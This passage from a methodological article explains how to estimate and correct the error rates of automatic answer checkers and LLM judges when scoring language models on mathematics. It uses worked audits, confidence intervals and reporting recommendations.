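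The two models were almost tied on the mathematics questions, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind. The difference between their J values was small enough to be chance, so it gave no warning of this error. Correcting each model separately gave an interval from −17.6 to +8.1 points, which contains the true difference but is too wide to show which model is better.

### Auditing each model separately

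To estimate a checker's error rates, people have to read some of the responses. The sample should come from accepted and rejected responses separately, for each model. Responses on which the checker returned no verdict can form a third group. True accuracy is then

a = (share accepted × share of accepted that are correct) + (share rejected × share of rejected that are correct)

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same weighted sum but groups responses by the model's stated confidence instead of the checker's verdict. The method needs only a random sample from each group and the group's true size.

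Suppose models A and B each give one response to 2,500 problems, and readers check 200 accepted and 100 rejected responses from each.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the checker | 2,185 | 2,254 |
| Rejected by the checker | 315 | 246 |
| Correct among 200 accepted responses read | 200 | 200 |
| Correct among 100 rejected responses read | 60 | 19 |
| Estimated true accuracy | 95.0% | 92.0% |
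| 95% interval | 92.9% to 96.1% | 90.2% to 92.9% |

The normal approximation behind MathArena's intervals fails here. It gives a width of zero when all 200 accepted responses are correct, as if nobody could have missed an error. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small samples. With z = 1.96, the Wilson interval for a share p of n responses is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

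For model A, the calculation runs as follows:

1. For 200 correct out of 200, the interval is 98.1% to 100%. Accepted responses are 87.4% of the total, so undetected errors among them could lower the estimate by 0.874 × 1.88 = 1.65 points.
2. For 60 correct out of 100, the interval is 50.2% to 69.1%. Rejected responses are 12.6% of the total, so this sample could lower the estimate by 1.23 points or raise it by 1.14.
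3. The samples are independent, so the downward uncertainties combine as √(1.65² + 1.23²) = 2.06 points. The upward uncertainty is 1.14 points.
4. The estimate is 0.874 + 0.126 × 0.60 = 94.96%, which gives an interval from 92.9% to 96.1%.

Combining the two models' uncertainties in the same way puts A ahead by 2.9 points, with an interval from 0.7 to 5.1. The audit therefore recovers the true order. If readers had checked only 100 accepted responses from each model, the interval would have included zero. Readers found no errors among the accepted responses they checked, but that group is so large that it still accounts for most of the downward uncertainty. If readers had instead drawn 300 of A's responses at random and found 285 correct, A's interval would have been 91.9% to 96.9%, which is about 50% wider.

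These intervals cover A's and B's accuracy on these 2,500 responses. Their accuracy on other problems is more uncertain, because the test could have included different problems. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates this kind of uncertainty for several leaderboards and finds that five of the seven models on one of them, Tau2 Airline, share the top tier.

The error rates need weighting too. Readers found 260 correct answers from model A, and the checker had rejected 60 of them, or 23%. But the readers saw about a third of the rejected responses and only one in eleven of the accepted ones. Scaling each group to its full size gives about 2,374 correct answers, of which the checker rejected about 189, a false negative rate of 8%.

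If a benchmark collects several responses per problem, the evaluator should also treat each problem's responses as a cluster, because checkers tend to repeat their mistakes on the same problem. *VeRA* (2026), which generates new versions of contest problems, illustrates the effect of clustering. Experts found no errors in 209 generated problems and their answers. If errors are independent, the true error rate is below 1.4% with 95% confidence. But the 209 problems came from 149 templates, and counting each template once raises that limit to 2.0%.

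Readers should not see the checker's verdict or the model's name. In the recommendation study, the labelling form showed the judge's verdict, which may have biased the human labels towards it. Human labels can also be wrong, especially on proofs. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) reviewed proofs that people had marked correct and a strict model had rejected. When the model was GPT-5 mini or stronger, most of the rejections were due to critical errors that the annotators had missed. A second reader should therefore review any disagreement between the first reader and a strong judge.

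### Combining a few expert labels with many automatic verdicts

Prediction-powered inference corrects the automatic score by adding the average difference between human and automatic verdicts on a random sample. Suppose human readers label a random 300 of model A's responses. The checker accepted 262 and the readers judge 286 correct, a difference of 24/300, or 8 percentage points. Adding this to the checker's 87.4% score on all responses gives 95.4%.

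A tuned version gives the automatic verdicts less weight when they predict the human labels poorly. With a useless judge, it uses only the human labels, whereas the Rogan–Gladen formula would divide by a number close to zero. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that even the untuned version is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. Their most efficient estimator uses how often accepted and rejected responses are correct, which the audit above also measures.

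Lee and colleagues show that Rogan–Gladen has the advantage of staying unbiased when the labelled responses are easier or harder than the ones being scored, provided the judge's error rates are the same on both. Prediction-powered inference can be biased by such a difference, so its labels should come from a random sample of the responses being scored. It can also be inaccurate when the judge is very poor. On Fiedler's biology questions, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and its interval excluded the true value.

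An automatic judge doesn't always save expert time. Choi and colleagues compared using human labels to measure a judge's error rates for a Rogan–Gladen correction with using them to score a random sample of responses directly. On MMLU-Pro, using the judge reduced the number of human labels needed for only 6 of 56 judge–model pairs. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as scoring a random sample directly.

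Those judges had no reference answer. A rule-based checker with one does much better, though its value depends on the model's accuracy. If the checker never accepts a wrong answer, Choi and colleagues' formula simplifies to

labels needed without the checker / labels needed with it = (1 − a)(1 − FNR) / (a × FNR)

With an FNR of 8%, the ratio is 11.5 for a model with 50% accuracy but only 0.6 for one with 95%. It exceeds 1 only when the model's error rate is higher than the FNR. On a nearly solved benchmark, the audit of accepted and rejected responses therefore makes better use of labels than the Rogan–Gladen correction does.

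Correcting scores is rarely worthwhile with a very small sample of human labels. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, describes a software package that does not apply a correction with fewer than 15 labels. Even with larger samples, a comparison can remain inconclusive. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the two sides of one comparison separately and got an interval from −14.6 to +19.7 points, which includes zero.

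### Ranking models on short-answer problems

Answer matching is enough to rank two models when the gap between their scores is larger than the checker's errors could explain. Suppose one model scores 90% and another 70%, and the checker accepts no wrong answers. Huang and colleagues measured false negative rates of up to 22% for rule-based checkers on mathematics. Even at that rate, the second model's true accuracy would be 70/0.78 = 89.7%, still below the first model's score.

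When two models' scores are closer together, each model needs its own audit. If comparing two short answers takes a minute, the 600 readings in the example above take ten hours. Readers who assume the answer key is correct will miss wrong reference answers like those that Zhai and colleagues corrected, so experts need to review the key separately, which takes far longer on a research-level benchmark.

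A model judge needs the same audit, even if it is used only to rank models. *UQ* (2025) ranked five models using six model-based validators of different strengths. The ranking changed with the validator, and more accurate validators didn't reliably give rankings closer to the correct one, although the strongest validator did recover the correct order.

### Measuring proof writing

A score for proof writing has to come from proof grading. Answer matching can still reduce the grading on problems with a short answer, because a solution with the wrong answer can't be a valid proof. Once someone has confirmed that the rejected answers are wrong, graders need to read only the remaining solutions.

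Reading arguments takes far longer than comparing answers. At 20 minutes per proof, 600 readings take 200 hours, while comparing the answers takes ten. A language model can do most of the grading if experts audit its verdicts. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) describes a plan for such an audit. The researchers fix the grading model's prompts, settings and outputs before anyone sees a human label. Annotators then mark the first substantive error in each rejected proof and classify it, for example as a false claim or a missing hypothesis. Finally, the researchers recompute the models' ranking from the human labels alone and check whether it matches the automatic ranking.

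Choosing the judge also takes a large sample. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, the best single judge on 200 proofs was no longer the best on 1,000, and the judges' intervals overlapped in both samples. An audit on model-written proofs doesn't carry over to students' work, since the judges that Mao and colleagues tested did worse on human solutions to the same problems.

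### Deciding whether to rely on one solution

A new problem usually has no reference answer to match against. If it resembles the problems in a benchmark, the model's score on that benchmark gives a rough prior probability that its answer is right. Sometimes the answer is easy to test directly, for example by substituting a claimed root into its equation. Otherwise an expert has to read the argument, or someone has to formalise it and check the formal statement.

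When a model produces many candidate solutions, an automatic filter can reduce the expert's work. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, calculate how many solutions an expert must read for each valid one found. If a share p of the candidates are valid, and the filter rejects a share r of the invalid ones and f of the valid ones, the average is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − f))

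Suppose 5% of the candidate solutions are valid. Without a filter, the expert reads an average of 20 solutions for each valid one. Nie and colleagues tested two filters on research-level problems, with f, the share of valid solutions rejected, held at 5%. One had GPT-5 mini judge each solution many times and rejected those with enough votes against them. It removed 42.6% of invalid solutions, which would reduce the average to 12.5 readings. Their own method, which has the model propose specific errors and then check each one separately, removed 60%, which would reduce the average to 9.

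Even then, only one in nine solutions that pass the filter is valid, so passing is no reason to trust a solution. The filter may also perform worse on new problems, because Nie and colleagues set the 5% limit using solutions whose validity they already knew.

### Labelling data for experiments on reasoning

Some experiments need a label for each solution, for instance to train a detector of flawed arguments. Answer matching is a poor source of these labels, and correcting the average score doesn't fix them. About 190 of model A's 315 rejected responses have correct answers, so treating rejected responses as failed reasoning could mislabel most of that group. If 30% of the 2,185 accepted responses have invalid arguments, about 650 more labels are wrong.

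A checker's errors also follow patterns. A checker that can't parse sets rejects correct answers written as sets, so a detector trained on its labels may learn to recognise set notation instead of bad reasoning. Gupta and Joshi describe a related problem in training, where researchers used a model's own wrong answers as reference answers. A statistical correction failed even with the true error rates, and only rechecking the labels worked.

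Experts should therefore read every argument in the set used to test the detector. At 20 minutes each, 200 arguments take about 67 hours, while reading all of model A's accepted responses would take more than 700. A step check or a model judge can label the larger training set, as long as the experts measure the labeling errors on a sample.

### What to report

Xin recommends naming the checker, its version, its extraction settings and the software it ran on, along with the share of inputs that received a verdict. Fiedler adds the judge's error rates for each model, and whether a correction used shared or separate rates. A reader who wants to check or reuse a mathematics score needs the following:

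- the prompt, the token limit and the number of responses per problem
- the checker's name and version, its extraction rules, its numerical tolerance and, for an answer judge, the model and prompt
- the share of each model's responses that received no verdict, and whether the score counts them as wrong
- how many accepted and rejected responses people read for each model, how many errors they found, and whether they could see the verdicts
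- the observed score, the corrected score with its interval, and the method of correction
- the version of the problem set, with any known faults in its statements or reference answers
- the saved responses and verdicts, so that others can score them again with a different checker
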